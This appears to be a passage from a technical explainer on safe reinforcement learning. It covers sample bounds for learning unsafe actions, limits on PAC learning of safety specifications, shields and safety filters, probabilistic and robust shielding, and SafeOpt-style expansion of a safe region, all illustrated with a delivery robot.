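The robot never marks "hall, south". A safe pair does no damage and leads only to states with at least one safe action, so neither condition can apply to it. The agent also never removes a mark, so its only possible error is to treat an unsafe pair as safe before it has finished.

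### How many samples it takes

Let T be the number of samples until the agent has marked every unsafe pair. For |S| states and |A| actions, Castellano and colleagues prove that

E[T] ≤ (L + 1) × (|S||A|/ρ) × log(|S||A| + 1)

where ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and the lag L is the largest number of steps the agent may have to wait before an unsafe action leads to visible damage. The proof divides learning into stages. The agent first finds the pairs that do damage directly, then the pairs that can lead to a state with no unmarked action, and so on backwards. Each stage is a bandit problem like the one above. A sample lands on a particular pair about once in |S||A| draws, and if that pair is unsafe, the sample exposes it with probability at least ρ.

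The table below gives the bound for 100 state-action pairs and a lag of 5, using a value of about 4.6 for the natural logarithm of 101. The last column uses a second version of the bound, in which the agent finds every unsafe pair with probability at least 99%.

| Smallest non-zero probability ρ | Expected samples, at most | Samples for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27,700 | 155,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 million | 15.5 million |
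| 0.000001 | 2.8 billion | 15.5 billion |

Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose, so the agent may need far fewer samples than the bound allows for. There are also far fewer unsafe events than samples, because each unsafe event marks a new pair. An agent with 100 pairs can therefore cause at most 100 unsafe events. This limit might be acceptable if an unsafe event means scraped paint, but not if it means injuring someone.

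They also compare the bound with the number of samples needed to learn an ε-suboptimal policy, which grows as |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²), and conclude that finding the unsafe pairs is much more efficient. This holds only when ρ is not too small. With 100 pairs, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, learning the policy takes about 100 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The barrier bound is far lower when ρ = 0.1, but it exceeds 100 million once ρ is below about 0.00003. The number of samples for reward learning doesn't depend on ρ, because an event with a probability of one in a million hardly affects an average.

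The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can sample any pair without having to travel there. At each step, the algorithm picks an unmarked pair at random and receives a sample of what happens. A simulator can provide such samples, but a real robot has to reach the top of the stairs before it can test them, and it may be unable to continue after a fall. If the owner uses a simulator, the theorem applies to the simulator's dynamics, so the robot's barrier will miss any rare slip that the simulator leaves out.

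Castellano and colleagues also tested a version that learns from ordinary episodes. A simulated robot moved at constant speed in a 5 × 5 square with an obstacle in the middle, and hitting the obstacle or a wall counted as damage. The researchers divided positions, headings and actions into a grid of about 28,000 state-action pairs. The robot learned its barrier over two million episodes, each of which ended at a collision or after 100 steps. It then learned to reach a goal using only unmarked actions, and it succeeded in all 100 test runs. A standard Q-learning agent without a barrier reached the goal in 49 of 100 runs after training for 20,000 episodes, and did no better after 50,000.

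This comparison leaves out the two million episodes that the first robot needed to learn its barrier, and the collisions in them. It therefore shows that a barrier helps once the agent has it, but not that learning the barrier first reduces total damage. The robot with the barrier also kept further from the obstacle than necessary. The grid may partly explain this, since one collision from anywhere in a grid cell marks that action as unsafe for the whole cell.

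### When the agent can stop testing

The bound on E[T] concerns the moment when the agent marks the last unsafe pair, but the agent receives no signal that this has happened. It only notices that damage has stopped, which would also happen for a while if one very rare danger remained.

Suppose two buildings differ only in the floor at the top of the stairs, which is safe in the first building but makes the robot slip with probability one in a million each time it crosses in the second. Even in the second building, the robot has about a 99% chance of crossing 10,000 times without slipping. Its data are therefore almost certain to be the same in both buildings, although the correct barrier is 0 in the first and −∞ in the second.

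A record of trials without damage puts an upper limit on the risk. If the chance of damage per trial is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean trials we can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions in later use match those in the tests.

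By this rule, 300 clean trials limit the risk to 1%, and 3,000 limit it to 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a fleet of robots that passes the stairs a million times a year could have up to 1,000 falls a year. The owner needs about three million clean trials to support a claim that the risk is below one in a million, and no number of trials brings the limit down to zero.

The owner can draw a stronger conclusion if ρ is known. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. The risk of a slip is then either zero or at least 0.001. If it is at least 0.001, the chance of 6,905 clean passages in a row is below 0.1%, so after such a record the owner can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the risk is exactly zero.

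An agent that tests forever finds every unsafe state-action pair with probability one, but an agent that stops after a fixed number of samples may have missed one by chance. Even with a known ρ, the decision to stop is safe only with high probability over the data.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

A better algorithm can't avoid the need for this kind of knowledge. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves this for a broad class of specifications written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing infinite runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step". The agent tries to maximise the probability that its run satisfies a given formula. "Never enter an unsafe state" is one of the simplest LTL formulas.

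Yang and colleagues ask whether the agent can learn such an objective in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense. For any ε and δ, the agent must find a policy within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

The proof uses a pair of MDPs, which a robot in a lift lobby can illustrate. At every step, the robot has to press one of two buttons. The good button opens the office door with probability p. The bad button opens the empty lift shaft with probability p, and the robot then rolls in. Otherwise nothing happens, and the robot presses again. The good button is on the left in world A and on the right in world B. A robot that always presses the good button never enters the shaft, while one that always presses the bad button eventually enters it with probability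 one.

During training the robot may test both buttons and return to the lobby after every mistake. If neither door opens in N presses, though, it has the same data in both worlds, so in at least one of them it picks an acceptable policy with probability at most 1/2. The chance that neither door opens is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of failure in the worse of the two worlds is therefore at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2, and keeping it at or below δ requires

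N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, the robot needs about 2,300 presses if p = 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. As p approaches zero, the required number grows without limit. The robot doesn't know p, so it can't choose an N that is large enough for every possible p.

The argument resembles Heaven or Hell, but there the difficulty is that the agent can't undo its first mistake. Here, even though the agent can undo every mistake during training and sample as often as it likes, it can't be sure that its data contain the one transition that matters.

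Yang and colleagues extend the argument from this example to all of LTL. They show that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Stay out of the shaft for 100 steps" is finitary, but "Never enter the shaft" is not, because a run that has been safe for a million steps can still violate it at the next one. They also ran several existing learning algorithms for LTL objectives on such problems and found that the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

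Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved the result for safety specifications under a looser definition. Their agent may revise its policy forever and only has to keep the total number of bad policies below some N that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

Suppose the robot can stay in parking bay 1 forever, or move once to bay 2 and stay there. In one world the floor of bay 1 has a tiny chance of collapsing at each step, and in the other the floor of bay 2 does. A policy that is nearly optimal in one world is bad in the other, because the robot stays parked forever, and any fixed chance of collapse at each step eventually leads to a collapse. If that chance is small enough, the agent probably sees no collapse while it produces its first 2N + 1 policies, so its experience is the same in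 both worlds. Each of these policies is bad in at least one world, so at least one world has more than N bad policies, which breaks the guarantee.

Alur and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of robustness. A specification is robust if a small enough error in the transition probabilities causes only a small loss in performance. Discounted reward is robust, but a requirement that something never happen is not. For example, a floor that gives way with probability one in a million per step will almost surely collapse eventually. A robot that estimated this probability as zero would be wrong by only one in a million, but it would expect to stay safe with probability one when the true probability of staying safe is zero.

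These theorems are consistent with the one about the barrier learner. In any finite MDP, the barrier learner finds all the unsafe pairs in finite expected time. That time depends on ρ and can be arbitrarily long even among MDPs with the same numbers of states and actions, so no single deadline works for all of them.

If every action carries some risk, B* is −∞ everywhere and the agent ends up with no permitted actions. The barrier assigns the same value to a risk of one in a billion as to a risk of one in two, so the agent can't use it to choose the safer action.

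### Assumptions and weaker promises that restore a guarantee

The most direct fix is to assume a known minimum for the nonzero transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues cite an existing algorithm that requires the user to specify this minimum and gives a PAC guarantee for LTL objectives. The minimum is available for a card game or a computer program that draws its own random numbers, but it is much harder to justify for a robot walking across a floor, where no physical law rules out a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping.

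If the declared minimum is too high, the guarantee fails without warning. Suppose the owner declares ρ = 0.001, but the robot slips with probability 0.00001. After the 6,905 test passages calculated above, the owner expects the chance of missing a danger to be at most 1 in 1,000, but the chance of missing this one is about 93%.

The owner may instead know the support without knowing how likely each transition is. Alur and colleagues mention a PAC algorithm for LTL that relies on this assumption. Knowing the support is even more useful for almost-sure safety, because the barrier depends only on that. The robot can therefore compute the barrier before its first trip. It marks every state-action pair that could do damage, then keeps marking pairs that could lead to a state with no unmarked action, until there are none left to mark. The robot then doesn't need to learn from unsafe events, and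 a shield can block the marked actions from the start. The only remaining risk is that the list of possible transitions omits a way the robot might slip.

Limiting the specification to the first H steps removes the need to know ρ, but it weakens the promise. A risk of at most p per step adds up to at most Hp, so very small probabilities stop mattering. Suppose the robot will pass the stairs 100 times before its owner replaces it, and the owner accepts a total risk of 1%. A risk of at most 0.0001 per passage is then low enough, and by the rule of three, about 30,000 test passages without an accident support that bound with 95% confidence. This doesn't guarantee almost-sure safety, and it doesn't cover the 101st passage.

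Discounting has a similar effect. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version of LTL in which a violation counts for less the later it happens. A run either satisfies "always safe" or doesn't in ordinary LTL, but in the discounted version a run that first becomes unsafe at step n has value 1 − λⁿ, where λ is a discount factor below 1, and a run that stays safe forever has value 1. They prove that an agent can learn such objectives to a guaranteed accuracy without knowing the transition probabilities.

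The discounted objective gives a different guarantee, though. With λ = 0.99, a robot that crashes with probability 0.00001 at each step will eventually crash with probability one, yet its expected value is about 0.999. Discounting works because this eventual crash barely lowers the expected value.

Discounting can also change the best policy. Suppose the robot should always stay on safe floor and eventually reach a goal, but can reach the goal only by leaving the safe floor. Under ordinary LTL, no run can satisfy both requirements. The discounted version takes the lower of the two requirements' values, which is highest when they are equal. With λ = 0.99, the best policy is to stay on the safe floor for about 69 steps and then head for the goal as quickly as possible, which is probably not what the owner who wrote "always safe" intended.

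A more general result, from *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), explains why both of these repairs work. Its central condition is uniform continuity, which requires that for any ε above zero there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Any objective that meets this condition is PAC-learnable, because the agent can ignore everything after step H and treat the problem as finite-horizon. For the discounted version of "always safe" with λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, a horizon of 459 steps is enough. Undiscounted "always safe" fails the condition for any ε below 1, since a single late step can change the score from 1 to 0.

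A designer can also keep the original specification but stop requiring a fixed accuracy. Yang and colleagues' 2021 paper cites an algorithm for "eventually" objectives that runs for a set time, then returns a policy and the smallest ε it can certify. That ε may be 1, in which case the certificate gives no information about the policy's quality.

### Budgets that every run must respect

For the almost-sure damage budgets described earlier, the agent's state includes its remaining budget k. Castellano and colleagues define a new damage signal that is 1 only if k falls below zero. In the enlarged MDP, staying within the budget means never triggering this signal. This is the same kind of problem as before, so the agent can use the barrier learner to find the unsafe combinations of state, budget and action.

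With 100 state-action pairs and a budget of 5, k can take six values, so the enlargement produces 600 combinations of state, action and k. With ρ = 0.1, this raises the bound on the expected number of samples from 27,700 to about 230,000, even if the lag stays at 5.

Castellano and colleagues reduce this cost by learning one number for each pair. An action that is safe with a certain budget is also safe with a larger one, so it is enough to know the minimal budget k*(s, a). The agent may take action a in state s if its remaining budget is at least k*(s, a). The minimal budget satisfies

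k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′)]

where damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if that transition can do damage and 0 if it can't. If the dynamics are known, the agent can find k* by starting from zero everywhere and applying this equation repeatedly. The starting point matters because the equation has other solutions. Adding 1 to every minimal budget gives another solution, for example, and an agent that used it would be needlessly cautious.

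The maximum in the equation covers every possible next state, however unlikely. Suppose the robot must cross a yard to reach the office and bumps into the gate with probability 0.01 on the way in. From the yard it can take a gravel path, which always scrapes its wheels, or a ramp, which scrapes them with probability 0.001. Both options have a minimal budget of 1, although the ramp is 1,000 times less likely to do damage. The whole trip has a minimal budget of 2, so it is forbidden with a budget of 1, even though a robot that takes the ramp would exceed that budget only once in 100,000 trips.

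The equation also depends only on the support, so missing data cause the same problem as before. If the robot has never seen the bump at the gate, it calculates a minimal budget of 1 for the trip. If the owner then sets the budget at 1, the robot's policy can exceed it.

A closely related requirement, the anytime constraint, is that the running total must almost surely stay within the budget at every step. This is equivalent to limiting the final total if damage can only accumulate, but not if the quantity can recover. For example, suppose a robot starts with 10 units of battery charge, needs 12 to reach the charger and would gain 5 there. Its net use would be 7, which is within the budget, but it would run out of charge before reaching the charger.

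Budgets of either kind can also make planning computationally hard, even when the agent knows the dynamics perfectly and nothing is random. When damage comes in whole units, k takes only a few values. If each step can do a different amount of damage, the number of possible totals may double at every step, reaching about a billion after 30 steps. Suppose the robot can accept or decline each job in a series. Each job earns some points and wears the wheels by some amount, and the total wear must stay below a limit. Choosing the jobs that earn the most points is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

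With two budgets, it can be hard to determine whether any acceptable policy exists. Suppose the robot must carry each load in one of two lifts, and a load wears the lift in proportion to its weight. Each lift's budget is half the total wear. The robot can stay within both budgets only if the loads divide into two groups of equal weight. Deciding whether they do is the partition problem, which is also NP-hard.

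Rounding the costs can make planning manageable because it leaves the robot far fewer totals to consider. If the robot rounds each cost up to the next multiple of 0.01, it never exceeds the real budget, but it may turn down a job that would have fit. If it rounds down, it keeps all those jobs but can exceed the budget by up to 0.01 per step, or 0.3 over 30 steps.

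## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks each action an agent chooses before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces any that is too risky according to a model. A designer who knows which transitions are possible can work out the dangerous actions in advance and build a shield against them. The agent can then use almost any learning method.

### A shield for a small floor

Suppose the delivery robot works on a floor of eight cells, one of which is an open stairwell.

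| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dry | dry | dry | dry |
| B | dry | polished | polished | stairwell |

At each step the robot tries to move north, south, east or west, and a move into an outer wall leaves it where it is. Moves from a dry cell always work. From a polished cell, the robot may slide one cell east whichever way it tries to go. The owner knows that a slide can happen, but not how likely it is.

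The owner works backwards from the stairwell:

1. Every move from B3 may end in the stairwell, so the owner marks B3 as unsafe.
2. Every move from B2 may end in B3, so the owner marks B2 as well.
3. Each of the other five cells has a move that is certain to end in one of those five, so there is nothing more to mark.

The shield blocks the four moves that could take the robot out of the five unmarked cells: south from A2, A3 and A4, and east from B1. It allows the other 16 moves. If the robot starts in an unmarked cell, every move it makes ends in one, so it never reaches the stairwell. The robot is therefore safe almost surely from its first step, including while it learns.

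Like the barrier function, the shield depends only on the support, so it blocks the same four moves whether the robot slides half the time or once in a billion moves. The owner also needs to model only the part of the world that affects safety, and can leave out how long deliveries take or what they earn.

The shield also never blocks a move that an almost-surely safe policy would make, because each blocked move could take the robot to a cell from which no policy can rule out a fall.

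*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at the AAAI conference in 2018) brought this method to reinforcement learning. Bloem and others had earlier proposed shields for enforcing safety rules on running systems. The paper treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible move at every step, and the agent wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The five unmarked cells are the "winning region" of this game. The rules can also involve time, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds", in which case the shield must track how long the valve has been open.

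Alshiekh and colleagues don't require a full model. A coarse, finite abstraction is enough if it is conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real world can do. Including slides that never happen makes the shield block more actions than it needs to, but the guarantee fails if the abstraction omits a slide that can happen. For example, if a leak could make the robot slide south from A4, a shield built from the old floor plan would still let the robot enter A4, and it could fall.

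### What a shield costs in reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering*, prove that overriding a learner's actions does not limit the reward it can eventually earn if the override is as permissive as possible. Researchers had often assumed that it does. The paper studies safety filters, the counterpart of shields in control engineering. A filter works directly on the original states, which may be continuous quantities such as position and speed, whereas a shield usually works on a finite abstraction.

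Their perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. On the small floor, this region is the five unmarked cells. The proof treats the filter as part of the world. If the robot tries to go south from A4, the filter might send it west, and the robot receives the reward for going west. In effect, the robot is learning in a world where "south from A4" means "west".

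Every policy in this filtered world acts as a safe policy in the real one and earns the same reward. In the other direction, every safe policy passes through the filter unchanged. The best filtered policy therefore earns exactly as much as the best safe policy, and a policy within ε of optimal in the filtered world satisfies

R(π with filter) ≥ R(best safe policy) − ε

from every starting state in the safe region. The theorem also covers learning. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one, and the agent stays safe while it learns.

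The result requires that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in the safe region, and that the dynamics don't change over time. The benchmark is the best policy that is safe almost surely. In the earlier delivery example, that policy takes the courtyard route and earns 60 points, so the robot still gives up the stairs, which would earn 80. If the filter also blocks the courtyard because the owner has no data about the ramp, the robot is left with the corridor and earns 40. The result doesn't cover this loss of 20 points, because such a filter is not as permissive as possible.

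The theorem also concerns an agent that trains with the filter in place. If the filter is added only after training, the agent may keep attempting blocked actions, and the constant overrides can make it oscillate.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. In one task the car drives to a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a wall, and in the other it drives fast around a circle inside a wall. The exact method for computing a filter works for at most about six continuous state dimensions, and the car has more than 40 continuous observations, so they trained neural networks to approximate a filter.

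Two filters use the networks. The value-based filter overrides the agent if a network classifies the car as unsafe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action, followed by a learned fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can stop safely. Over five training runs per task, the rollout-based filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either constrained policy optimization or an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at each violation.

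On the goal task, agents trained with either filter earned about as much reward as the ordinary learner. Constrained policy optimization earned much less in the same training time but caught up with longer training. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned the most reward, probably because it wasted less time on driving that ended at the wall.

These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test its conditions, because neither filter is known to be perfect. The rollout-based filter also had a simulator to check each action and a known safe state, the stationary car, whereas an aircraft can't make itself safe by stopping. The filter's record of zero violations therefore doesn't show what would happen if the dynamics were unknown.

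### Why limits on each step don't limit the whole run

If every action carries some risk, a zero-risk shield, like the barrier, leaves the agent with no permitted actions. Many designers therefore accept a small total risk. A common method, sometimes called a δ-shield, blocks any action that raises the risk by more than a set amount at that step.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a shield doesn't keep the total risk within a limit. In a version of the paper's example, there are three wet patches on the robot's route, and it falls with probability 0.1 on each one it crosses. It can walk around either of the first two but not the third. The owner accepts a total risk of 0.2.

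If the robot crosses all three patches, its risk is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is too high. If it walks around one, its risk is 0.19. The safest route has a risk of 0.1, and crossing the first patch raises this by 0.09, to 0.19. The comparison at the second patch is the same, so a shield that allows an increase of 0.09 per step lets the robot cross all three. A stricter shield makes it walk around the first two, although the owner would accept crossing one of them. Whether the robot may cross the second patch depends on whether it crossed the first, and the shield keeps no record of that.

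Keeping a record doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the east or west wing with equal probability. Each wing has a shortcut with a 0.02 risk of a fall and a corridor with no risk, and the owner accepts a risk of up to 0.01 per delivery. A robot that takes the shortcut only in the east wing has a risk of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which is acceptable, and the same is true of a robot that takes it only in the west wing. But a robot that takes the shortcut in whichever wing it reaches has a risk of 0.02, which exceeds the owner's limit.

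When the robot arrives in the east wing, the shield can't observe what the robot would have done in the west wing. Allowing both shortcuts lets some robots exceed the limit, but blocking either one interferes with a robot that would have stayed within it. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can make every policy safe while leaving every safe policy alone. When the limit is zero, the ordinary shield makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy alone.

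A designer can still guarantee safety by deciding in advance which risks to allow, for instance the shortcut in the east wing but never the one in the west. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs of an agent's choices. They add one recorded choice at a time and keep it only if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still meets the risk limit. They can also update the shield between runs. Updating it during a run is unsafe because the shield might allow the shortcut in whichever wing the robot arrives in, which again gives a risk of 0.02.

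The table shows the risk and the share of the agent's actions that each shield allowed in two of the tests. In both, the agent had trained for reward without regard to safety.

| Shield | Power management, limit 0.01 | Drone delivery, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.240 |
| Step-by-step limit | 0.479, practically all allowed | 0.240, practically all allowed |
| Zero risk | 0, 77% allowed | 0, 21% allowed |
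| Built from logs | 0.010, 79% allowed | 0.200, 66% allowed |

In the power management test, the step-by-step shield had no effect, and the agent's risk was almost 48 times the limit. The shield built from logs met the limit in both tests, but with a limit of 0.01 it allowed only slightly more than the zero-risk shield. The step-by-step and log-based shields both need the exact transition probabilities.

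### Building a shield from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the designer knows the transition probabilities. The method samples every action in every state many times in a simulator, then uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to give each probability a range of values consistent with the counts. The result is a robust MDP, a model with sets of possible probabilities instead of exact ones.

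The intervals can be wide. Suppose a model has 100 unknown transitions, and the designer wants all the intervals to be correct at once with 95% confidence. If the robot never slips in 10 trials of a move, the interval for the probability of a slip runs from 0 to about 0.56. The upper end falls to about 0.008 after 1,000 trials without a slip, and to about 0.0004 after 20,000.

The shield has to keep the risk of an unsafe event at or below a limit p, even if an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. It gives the agent a risk budget of p at the start of each run. With every action, the agent assigns a budget to each state it might reach next. The shield allows the choice if the average of these budgets, under the worst probabilities, is no larger than the current budget. The agent may not assign a state a budget below the lowest risk that the shield can guarantee from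 there.

In the lift example, the robot can assign a budget of 0.02 to the east wing and 0 to the west wing, for an average of 0.01. The shield then has the robot's plan for the wing the robot doesn't reach. Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns shields without this information, so the two results are compatible.

Uncertainty about the probabilities makes the shield stricter. If the chance of arriving in the east wing is known only to be between 45% and 55%, the worst-case average is 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.011, which is over budget. The robot can still take the shortcut on about 91% of its visits to the east wing, since the shield permits random choices.

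Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe in the true MDP, as long as the true probabilities lie within the intervals. With 95% confidence in the intervals, the guarantee is

P_data(P_world(unsafe event) ≤ p) ≥ 0.95

where the outer probability refers to luck in the samples and the inner one to chance during a run. The shield for the small floor guaranteed an inner probability of exactly zero and needed no samples. Here "almost surely" has become "with high confidence, below a threshold". With p = 0.01, the overall chance of an unsafe event in a run could be as high as about 6%, because the guarantee sets no limit on the risk in the 5% of cases where the data mislead.

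More samples don't reduce the threshold to zero. To reach zero, as in the previous section, the designer must supply the support or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. A designer who knows the support can build a zero-risk shield without samples, provided a zero-risk policy exists. Samples are useful when the designer will accept some risk and needs to know how much each action carries.

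The second half of the theorem guarantees that the shield also allows a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy for the true MDP, and the gap shrinks as the intervals narrow. How quickly it shrinks depends on the slack in the safety limit, as it did for the constrained MDPs of Vaswani and colleagues. For example, let γ = 0.9, let the largest error in any transition distribution be 0.0001, and ignore the theorem's other sources of error. If the safest policy beats the safety limit by 0.05, the bound on lost reward is about 18% of the highest possible total reward. If it beats the limit by only 0.005, the bound is about 81%. These are worst-case figures, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

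The experiments covered two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. With few samples, they were too restrictive, and in one Pacman version the intervals were too wide to build any shield. As the number of samples grew, the agents' rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

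Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tested a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. It often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level with small and medium samples, which shows what the intervals add. The robust shields' successes are weaker evidence because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Fifteen episodes without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 18%, so the case for these shields depends mainly on the proof.

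### Who collects the data

A simulator that can start in any state lets the designer test the top of the stairs 20,000 times without breaking a robot. Without one, the data must come from the real world before the shield exists, for example from old records. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from a fixed dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, each action the shield allows can be followed by a policy that has at least a 1 − θ chance of reaching the goal without an unsafe event. The 1 − θ bound applies to each action separately, so this shield has the same weakness as the step-by-step shield at the wet patches. The guarantee also does not limit how many accidents happened while the records were being collected.

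In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) object that collecting data first and adding the shield later ignores safety during collection. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and that the agent always starts from the same state. The agent begins with a very cautious shield. After every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm updates its probability estimates from the agent's experience and recalculates the shield.

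The shield normally allows an action if, under the worst probabilities in its estimate, the agent can stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. A shield this cautious can block actions because it has no data about them, and then never get the data that would clear them. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random among all actions, including blocked ones. In some of their tests, this let the agent find better routes, but it also means the agent isn't guaranteed to be safe while it learns.

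Over 100 runs in each of five simulated environments, training with the method produced about as many violations in most environments as training with a shield built from the true probabilities. Compared with no shield, the method made the most difference in two environments. In one, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, the unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes and the shielded agent's in none. In the other, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99.2% to about 4%.

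The 5% limit didn't hold in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. In that task, the shield rarely found an action that met its limit and mostly fell back on the safest one available. It also doesn't track risks already taken. The default method for estimating intervals gives no statistical guarantee with finite data. Brorholt and colleagues also tried a method that does, but it needed more data and was sometimes still too imprecise to be useful.

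The length of the lookahead also changed the results. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shielded agent took the dangerous road and was again unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. Near the gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

Another approach is to collect all the data with a policy that is already safe. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026), this policy can be an engineer's controller with some randomness added. It doesn't have to perform well, but it is assumed to stay within a safe set of states. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard to ensure and that in practice the policy may have a small chance of entering an unsafe state. The approach avoids dangerous exploration only if someone has already found a safe policy. The data also cover only the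 places this policy visits. If the robot's controller always uses the back corridor, the data include nothing about the courtyard ramp, and a cautious shield built from them would keep the robot in the corridor.

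## Expanding a known safe region

A robot that has only used the back corridor can extend its knowledge if similar situations have similar outcomes. In Heaven or Hell, the agent learns nothing about one door by looking at the other. But if a robot rounds a corner safely at 1 metre per second, it can reasonably expect to be safe at 1.05, and once it has tested 1.05 it can try going faster. Several algorithms have safety proofs based on this idea. They assume a limit on how quickly the outcome can change, take measurements in a region or under a policy that the designer knows to be safe, and use the limit to certify what lies nearby.

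### How one measurement certifies its neighbours

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a popular algorithm of this kind, in 2015. At each step, the agent picks an input x and receives a noisy measurement of f(x), where f is an unknown function. It must never pick an x for which f(x) is below a threshold h. For the robot, x could be its speed at the corner in metres per second and f(x) its clearance from the wall in metres, with h = 0.5. In the original version, f is also the quantity the agent tries to maximise. Later variants allow separate safety functions, which this robot would need.

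The designer supplies some inputs that are safe from the start, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast f can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the rule that follows. If the agent has a lower bound ℓ(x) on f(x), it may add x′ to its safe set when

ℓ(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h

Suppose the clearance at 1 metre per second is at least 0.8 metres and the designer assumes L = 0.5, so each extra metre per second reduces the clearance by at most 0.5 metres. The robot has 0.3 metres to spare, which certifies a radius of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so it may take the corner at up to 1.6 metres per second. If the true constant is 1, the radius should have been only 0.3. The clearance at 1.6 metres per second could be as little as 0.2 metres, and the robot would have no warning before it tried that speed.

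If the assumed constant is high enough, the robot can safely repeat the step. Suppose the clearance actually falls by 0.25 metres for each extra metre per second, and the measurements are exact. At 1.6 metres per second the robot measures a clearance of 0.65 metres, which certifies another 0.3 metres per second. At 1.9 it measures 0.575, which certifies another 0.15. The steps keep halving, and the speed approaches 2.2, where the clearance is exactly 0.5. The assumed constant was twice the true slope, which slowed the robot's progress but didn't put it in danger. With noisy measurements, the robot would stop somewhat short of 2.2.

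SafeOpt considers safe inputs where a value of f as high as the data allow would certify a new input as safe, and safe inputs that could still turn out to be the best. It tests whichever of these has the widest error bar, so it doesn't always test at the edge of the safe set.

SafeOpt can't reach safe inputs that lie beyond unsafe ones. If the robot sways dangerously between 2.2 and 3 metres per second but runs steadily above 3, SafeOpt never tests the higher speeds, because the robot would have to pass through the unsafe ones first. SafeOpt therefore converges to the best input that it can reach safely, which may be worse than the best safe input.

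### Error bars from a Gaussian process

SafeOpt gets its lower bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that turns measurements into an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input x. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows further away. The designer chooses the model's kernel, a function that specifies how closely the values at any two inputs are related. The error bar at x runs from the lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where β scales its width.

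The scaling factor β strongly affects what the agent may do. If the estimate at 1 metre per second is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.05, then β = 2 gives the lower bound of 0.8 used above. With β = 6, the lower bound is 0.6 and the certified radius shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. With β = 10, the lower bound is 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the measurement certifies no new speeds.

For the safety proof, β must be large enough that

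P(f(x) lies within its error bar for every x, at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability here refers to noise in the measurements, since f itself is fixed. The available formulas for β have the form

β = B + a noise term

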